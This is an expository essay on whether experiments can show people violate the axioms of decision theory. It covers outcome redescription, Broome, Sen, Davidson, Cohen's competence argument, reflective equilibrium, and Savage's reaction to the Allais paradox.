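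This utility function is useless for prediction, because nobody can work out the utilities for a new question until she has answered it. It is also useless as advice, because it permits every choice. Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without constraints on how to interpret outcomes, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints" (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin, 2021, *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*).

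### Broome's traveller

John Broome asked where redescription should stop. In his example, a traveller named Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He chooses Rome over mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He sees choosing Rome over mountaineering as cultured, not cowardly. His choices form a cycle, although most people would understand his reason for each one.

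Maurice can answer that "home" covers two outcomes, since only staying at home after turning down the mountains makes him a coward. His order is then

home (Rome declined) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (mountaineering declined),

which is transitive. The trouble is that Herb gave the same kind of answer.

Broome used this problem against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. His essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two versions of the view. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your little finger, but thinks that some combinations are, such as circular ones. Decision theory suits the moderate version, because its axioms concern only how preferences fit together.

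A moderate Humean needs transitivity to rule out some preferences, but it rules out none if people may split an outcome whenever this removes a circle of preferences. She therefore has to limit the splitting. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out two limits that Broome proposed. The first treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any distinction but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in such a way.

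For Broome, these amount to the same condition. Maurice may count staying home as two outcomes if it is rational to care about having been a coward. Herb can't do the same with buying Fiat shares, because he cares only about his return, and the return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on which other shares he could have bought.

Both limits imply that some single preferences are irrational, such as Herb's preference for a Fiat when the alternative is a Renault over a Fiat when the alternative is a Volkswagen. A Humean can't accept this. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

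If Broome is right, a test of transitivity also depends on a judgement about what it is rational to care about. An experimenter who reports that Maurice broke the axiom has assumed that it isn't rational for him to care about cowardice here. Another experimenter who thinks it is rational could see the same choices and conclude that he didn't break it. Watching Maurice repeat the same cycle of choices would not help them agree.

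The judgement isn't always easy. In a variation that Filipović discusses, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to the mountains. Broome's test is whether a fact changes how good the outcome is, but anyone unsure whether feeling silly is a good enough reason will be equally unsure whether it makes staying at home worse.

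The philosopher James Dreier tried to avoid such judgements by asking about more of the person's own preferences. If Maurice prefers home (Rome declined) to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer home (Rome declined) to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because staying at home when mountaineering is available means declining mountaineering. But he can imagine it. If he wouldn't prefer being at home, with no cowardice involved, to being on a mountain, his preferences are intransitive even after the redescription.

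Mamou objects that this question suits only people with Maurice's reasons. Mauricette makes the same three choices for different reasons. She picks mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She would answer no to Dreier's question, though her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. The right question for her is whether she would prefer Rome without homesickness to home, so the tester has to know her reasons before choosing the question. Filipović adds that Herb could pass Dreier's test just by reporting the imaginary preferences it requires. The test gives transitivity some content, but its evidence is what people say about choices they can never make.

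### Sensible choices that depend on the menu

The economist Amartya Sen gave examples in 1993 in which redescription is plainly reasonable. In one, a guest thinks it rude to take the largest slice of cake. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice, she takes the medium one, but when there are only a small and a medium slice, she takes the small one. Her choices break a condition more basic than transitivity: someone who chooses an option from a larger menu should also choose it from a smaller menu that still contains it. Anyone who always picks the top option in a fixed ranking without ties will satisfy this condition.

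Politeness can also make choices cyclic. Suppose you choose between two fruits and your host eats the other. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, you politely take the small one.

In another of Sen's examples, a woman would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays away. Her choice between tea and staying away should not depend on a third option she doesn't want, but she learns from the offer of cocaine what kind of household it is. Baccelli and Mongin describe how the economist Walter Bossert modelled this. When only tea is on offer, "tea" is an uncertain prospect, which might mean tea in a house where people take cocaine or tea in one where they don't. The offer of cocaine removes the uncertainty. She is therefore choosing between different prospects in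 the two cases, and a single stable ranking can explain both choices.

Sen concluded that rationality involves more than formal conditions on choices. A tester who knows only which slice the guest took can't tell whether the guest was being polite or inconsistent.

### Do we have to assume coherence to find preferences at all?

Donald Davidson thought that we assume coherence even earlier, when we decide that someone has a preference. He compared preference to length. If a student reports that rod a is longer than rod b, b is longer than c, and c is longer than a, we suspect that she misread the ruler or that a rod expanded in the heat, not that length can be circular. Davidson thought that when someone's preferences seem circular, we should likewise suspect that we misread them or that they changed.

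Davidson also argued, more generally, that we could not discover that a person's attitudes are mostly incoherent, because we have to assume that they are mostly coherent to understand the person at all. An action can result from many combinations of belief and desire. A man who takes an umbrella on a dry morning may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. He may even expect rain, want to get wet, and believe that umbrellas attract water. To rule out the last combination, an interpreter has to assume that the man's beliefs are mostly sensible and fit his other attitudes. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

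Daniel Dennett defended a stronger version. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes his view that we attribute beliefs and desires to a person by treating them as fully rational. If a man contradicts himself, we may doubt that he means what he says or credit him with an irrational set of beliefs, but Dennett thought neither description was stable. On this view, an experiment could not show that people systematically reason irrationally, because creatures that did so would not have beliefs.

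Stich replies that we describe irrational people all the time. He cites an experiment in which Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four half-masked cards and asked which masks they had to remove to check the rule that if a card has a circle on the left, it has a circle on the right. One card showed a circle on the left, and another showed no circle on the right. People needed to look under both masks, but many named only the first card. When they removed both masks and found a circle under each, some agreed that the second card broke the rule but still insisted that they had only needed to check the first.

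We can understand exactly what some people believe even though it doesn't make sense. Stich explains that to attribute beliefs to others, we need only assume that they are similar to us, not that they are rational. We can imagine making their mistake ourselves. We doubt that we have understood someone only when we can't imagine making the same error.

Mongin (2018) attributes to David Lewis the thesis that decision theory is only common-sense psychology stated in formal language, and rejects it as too simple. If the thesis were right, a person who was very far from maximising expected utility would not have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

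These arguments support transitivity much more strongly than independence. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it is hard to say which of the three she wants most. But someone who takes the sure million and then gambles on the five million is easy to understand. We know what she prefers in each pair, and we can explain her preferences to someone who has never heard of independence. So independence doesn't seem to be part of what we mean by "prefer", even if transitivity is.

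### What Davidson learned from his experiments

In his experiments with Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel, Davidson tried to measure both utilities and subjective probabilities. A choice between bets depends on both, so the experimenters had to fix one to find the other. They used a die with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three, because people might favor heads on a coin or a particular number on an ordinary die. If a participant doesn't care which syllable wins the better prize, she treats the two as equally likely.

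Suppose she is then indifferent between a bet that pays a on one syllable and b on the other, and a bet that pays c and d. If she maximises expected utility,

½u(a) + ½u(b) = ½u(c) + ½u(d), so u(a) − u(c) = u(d) − u(b).

The experimenters could compare differences in utility this way without asking anyone how much they liked money. But they had to assume that the participant cared only about the prizes and that her preferences stayed the same from one bet to the next.

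Davidson's later study with Merrill Carlsmith cast doubt on the assumption of stable preferences. Circular choices faded with practice alone, so Davidson concluded that making choices changes later ones. If so, a theory with fixed preferences could not predict choices accurately even in a well-controlled laboratory. He was also puzzled that the pooled choices were so consistent from the start. He could not construct a theory that explained this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

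The study gives less support to Davidson's later view than he thought. Pooling someone's answers does not guarantee a consistent order, as the person with three shifting rankings showed. Five options make ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of majority choices, of which only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 are transitive. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would produce a transitive pattern about 12% of the time. (With three options it would be 75%, which is a reason to use more than three.) Davidson did have to decide that the more frequent choice was the real preference, but he didn't find circles everywhere, and that decision alone would not have prevented them.

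Davidson's comparison with length also allows for error. We can tell that one measurement is wrong because most of the others agree, and we can identify a circle in someone's preferences because most of their other preferences are consistent. The typical participant in Dembo and colleagues' budget experiment, who came close to maximising some utility function, fits this view. But "largely coherent" is vague, and he gave no number of violations at which a person stops having preferences.

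### How experimenters can limit redescription

An experimenter can decide before the test what will count as the same outcome. She can also remove the other concerns participants are most likely to have, for instance by paying them privately so that nobody has to be polite or look brave. A participant may still care about something unexpected. In the budget experiment, someone who overspends on a favourite account breaks stochastic dominance if the outcomes are amounts of money, but not if "$20 from my favourite account" is a separate outcome. Few people would think it rational to give up money so that the rest comes from a favourite account, so Broome's judgement is easy to make here.

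If someone suggests an extra concern after the test, the experimenter can check whether it predicts new choices. A guest who takes the small slice out of politeness should take the largest when she is eating alone. The woman put off by the cocaine should also decline an offer of only tea if she hears about the drug from someone else. We can't test Herb's explanation this way unless he can say what about Volkswagen makes Fiat worse.

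Baccelli and Mongin put the regret explanation of Allais's choices through this kind of examination. They first point out that it is incomplete. If people regret choosing 1B when 1A would have paid, they should also regret choosing 1A on the ten tickets where 1B would have paid $5 million. When we include every regret, the two choices turn out to be the same:

| What the person chose | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
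|---|---|---|---|
| 1A or 2A | no regret | missed $5 million, got $1 million | no regret |
| 1B or 2B | no regret | no regret | missed $1 million, got nothing |

A person who wants to avoid regret and compares the options ticket by ticket will therefore choose A both times or B both times. Regret can produce Allais's pattern if a separate draw decides each option, as Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden assumed in their regret theory. An experiment could test whether regret is the cause. If it is, people should show the pattern with separate draws, but not when one ticket decides both options and they know they will see which ticket was drawn.

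An explanation based on disappointment works better. A person is disappointed when she gets less than she could have expected from the same lottery. Option 1B pays $1.39 million on average and 2B pays $0.5 million, so winning nothing is more disappointing with 1B. Baccelli and Mongin show that David Bell's simple theory of disappointment can produce the typical answers for a very cautious person. But in this theory the value of one ticket depends on what the other tickets pay, which the sure-thing principle rules out. They conclude that no version of the strategy they tried both explains Allais's choices and saves the principle.

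Wolfgang Schwarz suggests keeping the expected-utility rule and constraining the utility function instead. For disappointment, a theorist would include the feeling in the outcome and specify how much it can lower utility. Baccelli and Mongin think this sort of model is impractical for regret, and Schwarz allows that they may be right. Still, a theorist could make the same prediction by putting disappointment either in the outcomes or in the rule for evaluating lotteries. Whether the choices count as a violation would then depend on where disappointment was put, and we could not tell from the choices alone which is correct.

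The most successful redescription that Baccelli and Mongin examine concerns Ellsberg's urn, and it changes the description of the uncertainty instead of the prizes. Take a small urn with one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. A person is unsure about the colours of the two balls as well as about which ball she will draw. If each ball is equally likely to be drawn, her chances of winning are:

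| Colours of the other two balls | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One of each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

In second-order expected utility theory, she calculates a bet's expected utility for each row, transforms it with a curved function, and then averages the results across the rows. Suppose that winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, that the rows have probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, and that the function is the square root. Red then scores 0.577 and black 0.493, while "red or yellow" scores 0.803 and "black or yellow" 0.816. She therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which are the typical choices in Ellsberg's problem. The theory explains these choices only by weakening the sure-thing principle, which it keeps for each kind of uncertainty separately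 but not for the two together.

### What a violation refutes

Three circular choices contradict transitivity only if the options were the same each time and the person's preferences did not change in between. An apparent violation shows that the axiom, the description of the options and the assumption of stable preferences can't all be true, but the choices alone don't show which is false.

Baccelli and Mongin compare this with the way scientists explain away failed predictions. A physicist may say that her apparatus was faulty, but she should have some evidence of the fault besides the failed prediction. We can apply the same standard to the cases here. We should change the description of the choice Sen's guest makes, because politeness also explains what she does at other meals. Davidson and Carlsmith's participants became more consistent from session to session, which is evidence that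 their choices were not stable.

Allais's choices are harder to explain away. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants switched in the same direction, which random changes of mind would not explain. Either they violated independence, or describing an outcome as "nothing" left out something they cared about. Anyone who defends the second explanation has to show that people dislike that outcome enough to account for their choices. On Broome's view, anyone who also wants to defend the choices as rational has to argue that it is rational to dislike the outcome that much.

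## Could experiments show that people are irrational?

Even after an experimenter has ruled out slips, changes of mind and every plausible redescription, participants who break an axiom are irrational only if a rational person would satisfy it. In 1981 the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that rules of rationality get their authority from ordinary people's own judgements. If he was right, finding that most people break a supposed rule is evidence that the rule is wrong, not that the people are irrational.

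Psychologists at the time were reporting many discouraging results about human reasoning. In December 1980, for example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 93 people with no training in statistics what Ronald Reagan would do as president. Stich recounts in *Is Man a Rational Animal?* that 68% thought he was more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers. That can't be right, because he couldn't do both without supporting unwed mothers. But Cohen points out in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (reprinted in 2008) that people could not drive cars if they were hopeless at judging uncertainty, and that the students who did badly in these experiments went on to run the institutions of modern civilisation.

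### How Goodman justified rules of inference

Cohen built on an idea from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). We justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule. Goodman asked what justifies the rule, and answered that it fits the inferences we actually make and accept. He admitted that this looks circular, but he thought the circle was harmless because we change a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman thought agreement between rules and inferences was all the justification either needed. The philosopher John Rawls later called this agreement "reflective equilibrium" and used the same method in ethics.

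Expected utility theory itself began with an adjustment of this kind, which Guala (1999), in *Economics and the Laboratory*, describes. Early writers on probability thought that a reasonable person values a gamble at its average payoff. Now suppose that someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays you 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. The average payoff is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

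which has no limit, so you should give everything you own for a ticket. No sensible person would. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli kept this judgement and changed the rule. He replaced money with its "moral value", which grows more slowly than money does. If a prize of 2ⁿ dollars has a value of n, for instance, the ticket's average value is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2, the same as the value of $4.

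Savage adjusted the other side when he kept his axioms and took back his answers to Allais.

These examples involve only a rule and some judgements about cases, which philosophers call narrow reflective equilibrium. Wide reflective equilibrium also includes other relevant theories. Brun (2009), in *Wer hat ein Problem mit irrationalen Präferenzen?* ("Who has a problem with irrational preferences?"), applies the method to decision theory, where the other theories include probability theory and philosophical accounts of action and the mind. The method also includes arguments about money pumps. We can revise any of these to make everything fit, and there may be more than one good way to do it.

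### Cohen's argument

Cohen compared reasoning to grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that speakers have an unconscious set of rules for their language, which he called their competence. Their performance is what they say and which sentences they accept, and it also depends on things like attention and memory. Stich gives the example "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." Most people think this is nonsense, but it seems to follow the rules of English. It means that what he wanted cost a certain sum, and what that sum would buy in Germany was amazing. People reject the sentence because they have trouble holding nested clauses in short-term memory. A linguist could collect any number of such errors without showing that English speakers have the wrong rules for English.

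Cohen argued that the same is true of reasoning:

1. We justify norms of reasoning by finding the simplest principles that fit most of ordinary people's intuitions about particular inferences. By an intuition, he meant an immediate and untutored inclination to judge that something is so.
2. A psychologist who wants to describe the competence behind those intuitions also looks for the simplest principles that fit most of them.
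3. The norms and the description of competence will therefore contain the same principles.
4. So the competence of normal people cannot fall short of the norms. If people had a different competence, they would have different intuitions, and we would have to revise the norms to fit.

Cohen thought that intuitions are evidence for norms of reasoning, not what the norms are about, just as meter readings are evidence for physical theories but not what physics is about. He accepted that people make mistakes, but he thought that experiments could reveal only slips, ignorance or the effects of trick questions.

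Applied to preferences, Cohen's argument defends people's rationality by rejecting axioms. According to Brun, someone who accepts the argument can respond to systematic violations in an experiment by saying that something interfered with the participants' competence, that the study was flawed, or that the theory is wrong. So if nothing interfered with the competence of the people who answered Allais's questions, and the questions were fair, the independence axiom is not a norm of rationality. Allais would have welcomed this conclusion, but Savage could not have accepted it.

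The distinction between competence and performance fits some of the evidence. Stich reports that only five of 128 university students solved Wason and Johnson-Laird's problem about the masked cards. In another version, participants had to check the rule that if an envelope is sealed, it has a fivepenny stamp on it. Of 24 participants, 22 got it right, although the two problems have the same logical form. Cohen could say that nearly everyone knows the right logical rule and that the strange cards stop people from applying it.

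But perhaps the participants knew how to enforce a familiar postal regulation but had no general rule for "if". Some of those who got the cards wrong stuck to their answer even after seeing what the masks had hidden, so their mistake was more than a slip. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know which rules people accept when they think about them, as well as how many people answer correctly.

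### Can a bad rule survive reflection?

Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, object that people can reflect on a bad rule and still accept it. Many gamblers believe that the longer a number fails to come up in a fair game, the more likely it becomes. They bet accordingly, and would probably endorse the rule if asked. Their rule and inferences agree, so both are justified on Goodman's account.

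Careful people have accepted the rule too. In an 1874 logic textbook, Henry Coppée wrote that if one face of a die has not appeared in very many throws, its chance of appearing grows until it is nearly certain. Coppée was professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania when the book first appeared, and Goodman had the same job when he published his theory.

Another of Stich and Nisbett's examples involves figures like these:

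| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Untreated | 287 | 41 |

In both groups 87.5% recovered, so nothing suggests that the treatment works. Many people who see such figures still conclude that it does, because so many of the treated patients got better. They also endorse the general rule that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely. But Stich and Nisbett admit that there is less evidence that people accept bad rules on reflection than that they use them.

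A defender of Goodman could reply that the gambler has not reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that one can often talk a gambler out of the fallacy by asking how earlier throws could affect the dice. But they found that argument can also push people towards the fallacy. They told a few people that a fair coin must produce about as many heads as tails in the long run, so some extra tails must follow a run of heads. The listeners began to doubt their correct view, and Stich and Nisbett stopped there because they thought it would be wrong to convert anyone. They concluded that the view people reach by reflecting may depend on who guides them.

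But the two arguments are not equally good. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row, and then on half of the next thousand tosses. The total is 510 heads in 1,010 tosses, or 50.5%. The proportion of heads gets close to half without any extra tails, so the argument for the fallacy fails. Someone who understands this has a reason to reject the fallacy that doesn't depend on who explained it to her.

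Brun similarly replies that in a wide equilibrium, the gambler's rule has to fit with probability theory and with what we know about causes, and it doesn't. Stich and Nisbett themselves appeal to causes when they correct a gambler. This reply saves reflective equilibrium but does not help Cohen, because if we can reject the gambler's intuitions for conflicting with probability theory, then his competence can differ from the norm.

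One could also insist that the rule is justified *for the gambler* because it agrees with his own practice. Stich and Nisbett find this bizarre, and nearly everyone would agree in the case of someone losing his savings at dice.

Stich and Nisbett consider using experts' judgement, rather than the gambler's own, to decide whether his rule is justified. The rule would then be unjustified because experts on probability reject it on reflection. But this account wrongly implies that a person contradicts herself if she says "The experts reject this rule, but they are wrong". Stich and Nisbett therefore propose that when someone calls a rule justified, she means that it fits the reflective practice of whichever group she thinks appropriate. They accept that some disputes about justification would then have no rational resolution.

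Appealing to experts works well enough for dice. It would not have settled the dispute over independence, because Allais and Savage were both experts.

### Does everyone reason by the same rules?

Stich's main objection to Cohen also comes from the comparison with grammar. French and Korean speakers have very different linguistic competences, and nobody asks which language is correct. If people's reasoning competences also differ, Cohen's method produces several sets of norms. Unlike with languages, we want to know which set is correct, and the method gives us no way to find out.

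Letting the majority decide which reasoning is rational would not help. When both parents are taller than about 95% of people of their sex, most people expect the couple's children to be equally far above average. On average the children are shorter than that, because the heights of parents and children are only partly related. If the majority's reasoning set the norm, this would be the right way to predict the children's heights, even though the predictions would be too high on average.

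Cohen suggested that reasoning competence may be innate, which might explain why everyone would have the same competence. Stich replies that we have to find out whether they do. He thinks the experiments make large differences in competence very plausible. Different scores alone don't show such differences, since people also differ in attention and memory. But Cohen had claimed that no experiment could show normal people's competence to be irrational. If his argument depends on everyone having the same competence, an experiment could at least undermine the argument.

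If our competence is innate, natural selection might have made it a good one. Stich finds an argument along these lines in Daniel Dennett's work: true beliefs generally help an animal survive, so evolution favours ways of reasoning that usually produce them, and such ways of reasoning are rational.

Stich answers with an experiment on rats by the psychologist John Garcia. The rats ate food with a distinctive flavour, and radiation then made them ill. After a single episode they avoided the flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. Stich suspects that most illnesses in wild rats have nothing to do with unusual food. If so, most beliefs that rats form this way are false, but evolution could still favour the habit because eating poison is much worse than missing a meal.

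This example is weaker evidence against the idea that evolution makes us good at *decisions*. A rat that gives up a harmless food because of a one-in-ten chance that it is deadly may be doing what expected utility theory recommends, even if it doesn't believe that the food is poisonous.

His other example is a toad species that learns from one bad experience not to eat a poisonous millipede, but keeps swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is full. The toad's way of choosing food usually works in the wild, where it doesn't encounter rolling pellets. Similarly, our ancestors did not have to compare an 11% chance of a million dollars with a 10% chance of five million. Even if evolution made people good at the decisions their ancestors faced, it could have left them bad at choices like this one.

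### Norms that ask for more than we usually manage

Stein (1994), in *Rationality and reflective equilibrium*, considers both the general argument that norms and competence can't diverge and the version that relies on reflective equilibrium. He concludes that neither shows that humans are rational. Brun explains where the reflective equilibrium version goes wrong for decision theory. Cohen allows us to revise an intuition only if it came from a performance error or contradicts other intuitions. But justifying a norm requires a wide equilibrium, in which we can also reject an intuition because it conflicts with a well-supported theory or a much simpler set of principles.

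Cohen's restriction makes sense if the aim is to describe a competence, as it is in grammar. The German words for "good" and "better" are *gut* and *besser*, and as Brun notes, it would be absurd to tell all German speakers that they ought to say *güter* because it is more regular. In decision theory, however, it is reasonable to aim for something better than what people already do.

In Brun's example, people choose between a cheap restaurant and a more expensive one with better food. Adding a third restaurant, with the same food as the cheap one but slightly higher prices, leads more people to choose the cheap restaurant over the expensive one, even though nobody picks the third. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. It is not absurd to suggest that being influenced in this way is irrational, though some people may deny it.

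Cohen answered Stein in the same issue of the journal, in *A reply to Stein*. Someone on Cohen's side could argue that wide equilibrium also depends on human judgement. Experts on probability are human, and someone has to recognise that a calculation is correct. So people must have some ability to reason well. An experiment that seemed to show otherwise would undermine itself, because the psychologists also had to reason about their results.

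I think this argument sound, but it proves much less than Cohen wanted.

It shows that some people can recognise good reasoning, often after years of training, but not that everyone already has the right rules. Similarly, the existence of mathematicians does not show that everyone knows calculus.

Brun suggests that Cohen and decision theorists mean different things by rationality. Cohen means a natural ability that all normal adults have, while decision theorists mean an ideal, which even they may find hard to live up to. People can meet some parts of an ideal and not others, so we don't have to choose between calling them rational and calling them irrational.

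If a norm has support beyond the participants' own intuitions, experiments can therefore show that people who violate it reason badly. The norms of probability have a lot of such support. Brun points out that in debates about preferences, nearly everyone takes probability theory for granted, while transitivity is in dispute. That is why it is less controversial to call the gambler irrational than to call someone with circular preferences irrational.

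### Can choices count against an axiom?

Defenders of expected utility theory often say that it is about how people should choose, so facts about how people do choose can't refute it. Brun thinks this defence achieves little. A critic can agree that the theory is meant as a norm and still ask why we should accept it. If the answer is that the theory is in reflective equilibrium with our judgements, then facts about those judgements are relevant to whether we should accept it.

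But having a preference is different from judging it to be rational. Someone may prefer 1A and 2B and also think it irrational to do so. We make the same distinction in ethics, where we don't conclude that lying is right because people often lie.

A theory of rationality has to fit some of our judgements about what is rational. If it contradicted nearly all of them, it would be a theory of something else. For example, a theory that always ranked the more easily obtained option higher would be a theory of convenience. But reflective equilibrium sets no limit in advance on how many judgements we may revise, and we may revise one that most people share. So even if everyone preferred exactly what they judged to be rational, the theory would only have to count a reasonable share of their preferences as rational, and could still count some very common ones as irrational.

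Drawing further conclusions from people's choices requires another claim about rationality. Brun discusses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's argument that if people typically break a supposed norm of rationality, that counts against the norm. This is more plausible for rationality than for morality, because we normally understand other people by assuming that they are mostly rational. But people could typically satisfy independence and still break it whenever someone offers them a guaranteed million.

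Dembo and colleagues' budget experiment shows why violations alone are a poor guide to which norms we should accept. If we judged norms by how far people depart from them, its results would have us give up stochastic dominance before independence. Hardly anyone wants to give up dominance first, because it is hard to find a reason for choosing a worse chance of the same money, but many people think there is a good reason for taking the sure million in the Allais problem.

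### Which judgements carry weight?

In *The logic of normative falsification*, Guala (2001) argues that Allais's results came to count as a genuine refutation partly because economists debated how to define a rational decision and how to justify a norm. Guala reconstructs several accounts of what could refute a norm of rationality.

If we define rationality as obeying the axioms, nothing can count against them, but calling someone irrational then means only that she has broken them. Oskar Morgenstern later held that the theory binds only those who accept it. On this view, someone who accepts the theory and violates it has made a mistake by her own standards, but the view gives nobody a reason to adopt those standards.

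Allais proposed studying the choices of people whom others generally consider rational for reasons unrelated to gambling. Such people pursue consistent goals and use suitable means. He also required them to respect stochastic dominance. Under this test, if they still violate independence, rationality does not require it. The test does not assume the axiom in dispute, but it does assume consistency and dominance, so it cannot provide evidence against them. It also assumes that a sensible person's choices are sensible, though sensible people make mistakes too.

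Savage suggested a different test in 1954. If a person thinks the matter over thoroughly and still has preferences that conflict with the sure-thing principle, she must abandon the principle or modify it. The test doesn't rely on a fixed definition of rationality, and the principle can fail it. But Savage did not say what thinking thoroughly involves.

Allais complained that Savage presented the choices that violate independence without the theory that explained them. People who have heard only the case for independence naturally see these choices as mistakes. They may see them differently after hearing Allais's view that a reasonable person also cares about how widely the possible results are spread.

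Guala concludes that a choice counts against a norm only if there is at least a sketch of a rival theory on which the choice is rational. A sketch is enough to cast doubt on the norm, even if a full replacement takes much longer. In this case it took about thirty years. In the early 1980s, economists such as Mark Machina developed theories that drop independence but keep transitivity and dominance, which Allais had treated as the minimum requirements of rationality.

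We can't expect every participant to offer a theory, but we can ask them for a reason. Imagine that Tom and Ruth both choose 1A and 2B. Tom answers quickly and has no opinion about whether his answers are consistent. Ruth has studied the table of tickets and can explain what independence requires. She has heard the arguments on both sides, gives the same answers a week later, and says that it is reasonable to want a guaranteed million when one is available. From Tom's choices we learn only what he preferred at the time. Ruth has also made a judgement about what is rational, knowing the relevant facts, and has kept to it after hearing the objections.

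Ruth's judgement doesn't refute independence by itself. Someone else may reflect just as carefully and agree with Savage, and a simpler or more widely applicable theory may be worth accepting even if it conflicts with some judgements. But if most people who had thought about it this carefully agreed with Ruth, defenders of independence would have to explain what those people were missing. An experimenter who wants to find out whether most people would agree with her has to present both sides fairly, since Stich and Nisbett could make people doubt a correct belief about coins with one plausible argument.

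## What do people do when shown that they have broken an axiom?

Leonard Savage was once in nearly the same position as the imaginary Ruth. Over lunch at a Paris conference in May 1952, Maurice Allais put the two choices to him, and Savage gave the pair of answers that his own theory rules out. He later changed one of them and wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics* that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. Experimenters have since shown many other people that they had broken an axiom, to see whether they react as Savage did.

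### How Savage changed his mind

Savage considered the same gambles described earlier, but with prizes half as large, $500,000 and $2.5 million. When he saw the prizes and percentages in a list, he preferred the certain $500,000 (1A) to 1B, and a 10% chance of $2.5 million (2B) to an 11% chance of $500,000 (2A). In the first choice, a chance at $2.5 million did not seem to him worth even a small risk of winning nothing. In the second, the chances of winning were nearly the same, so he chose the gamble with the larger prize.

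Savage then pictured the options as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. As the table of tickets for Allais's choices showed, 89 of them pay the same whichever option he picks from a pair, so he considered only the other eleven. On those tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He chose the $500,000, so he still preferred 1A to 1B but now preferred 2A to 2B.

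Savage admitted that he still felt drawn to his first answers. Picturing the tickets also doesn't settle which answer to change, because someone who would take the ten chances in eleven could keep 2B and switch from 1A to 1B.

### Was there an error to correct?

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, divide his change of mind into four steps:

1. Looking at the percentages, Savage preferred 2B to 2A.
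2. Thinking about the tickets, he found that he preferred 2A if he assumed that one of the eleven would win, and was indifferent if he assumed that one of the others would.
3. He put these attitudes together and concluded that he preferred 2A overall.
4. He now had two opposite preferences, and the old one disappeared.

Only the third step is reasoning. Savage did not argue himself into wanting to keep the $500,000 or out of his old preference. He wrote that when he notices that some of his preferences form a circle, he finds that he no longer holds at least one of them.

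The paper's title refers to John Broome, who doubts that people can reason their way to satisfying a requirement of rationality just by believing that it is one. Dietrich and colleagues think Savage avoids this difficulty because he applies the sure-thing principle directly to the gambles, without starting from the belief that rationality requires it, and the result seems right to him.

It is harder to say what was wrong with Savage's first preference for 2B. According to his own theory, the percentages included everything that matters about 2A and 2B, and he made no arithmetic mistake. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that he simply trusted the preference he formed while thinking about the tickets more than the one he formed while looking at the percentages. This was natural for him, because his theory describes every act by its result in each state of the world. Someone else might follow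 the same steps, notice the same conflict, and lose the new preference instead.

Savage gave another example of an error in preferences. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he would not pay $93.85 for a radio. Savage thought the man was wrong to be tempted, but perhaps the man's mistake is being too careful with small sums. His two attitudes are inconsistent, and deciding which is mistaken takes a further judgement.

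Savage compared the sure-thing principle to a rule of logic, so he would probably have kept it even if other people rejected it. The economist Itzhak Gilboa defines behaviour as rational for a person if she does not want to change it after someone has explained the analysis to her. By this definition, Savage's first answers were irrational for him, but the same answers are rational for anyone who hears his argument and keeps them. Most of the experiments below apply some version of this test.

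### Allais's "experimental definition of rationality"

Allais wanted experiments to show what rationality requires. He and his opponents at the Paris conference disagreed about how a rational person would choose. According to *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019), he did not intend his two choices as evidence that ordinary people fail to maximise expected utility. He already believed this, and so did most of his opponents. The economist Paul Samuelson, who defended expected utility theory at the conference, called it rather insignificant as an explanation of how real people behave.

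Allais proposed defining rationality by studying the choices of people whom others consider rational, and called this the "experimental definition of rationality". He chose these people in advance, and most were decision theorists or students at the École des Mines, an elite engineering school. Critics mocked this selection because doing well in exams does not show that someone makes sensible choices.

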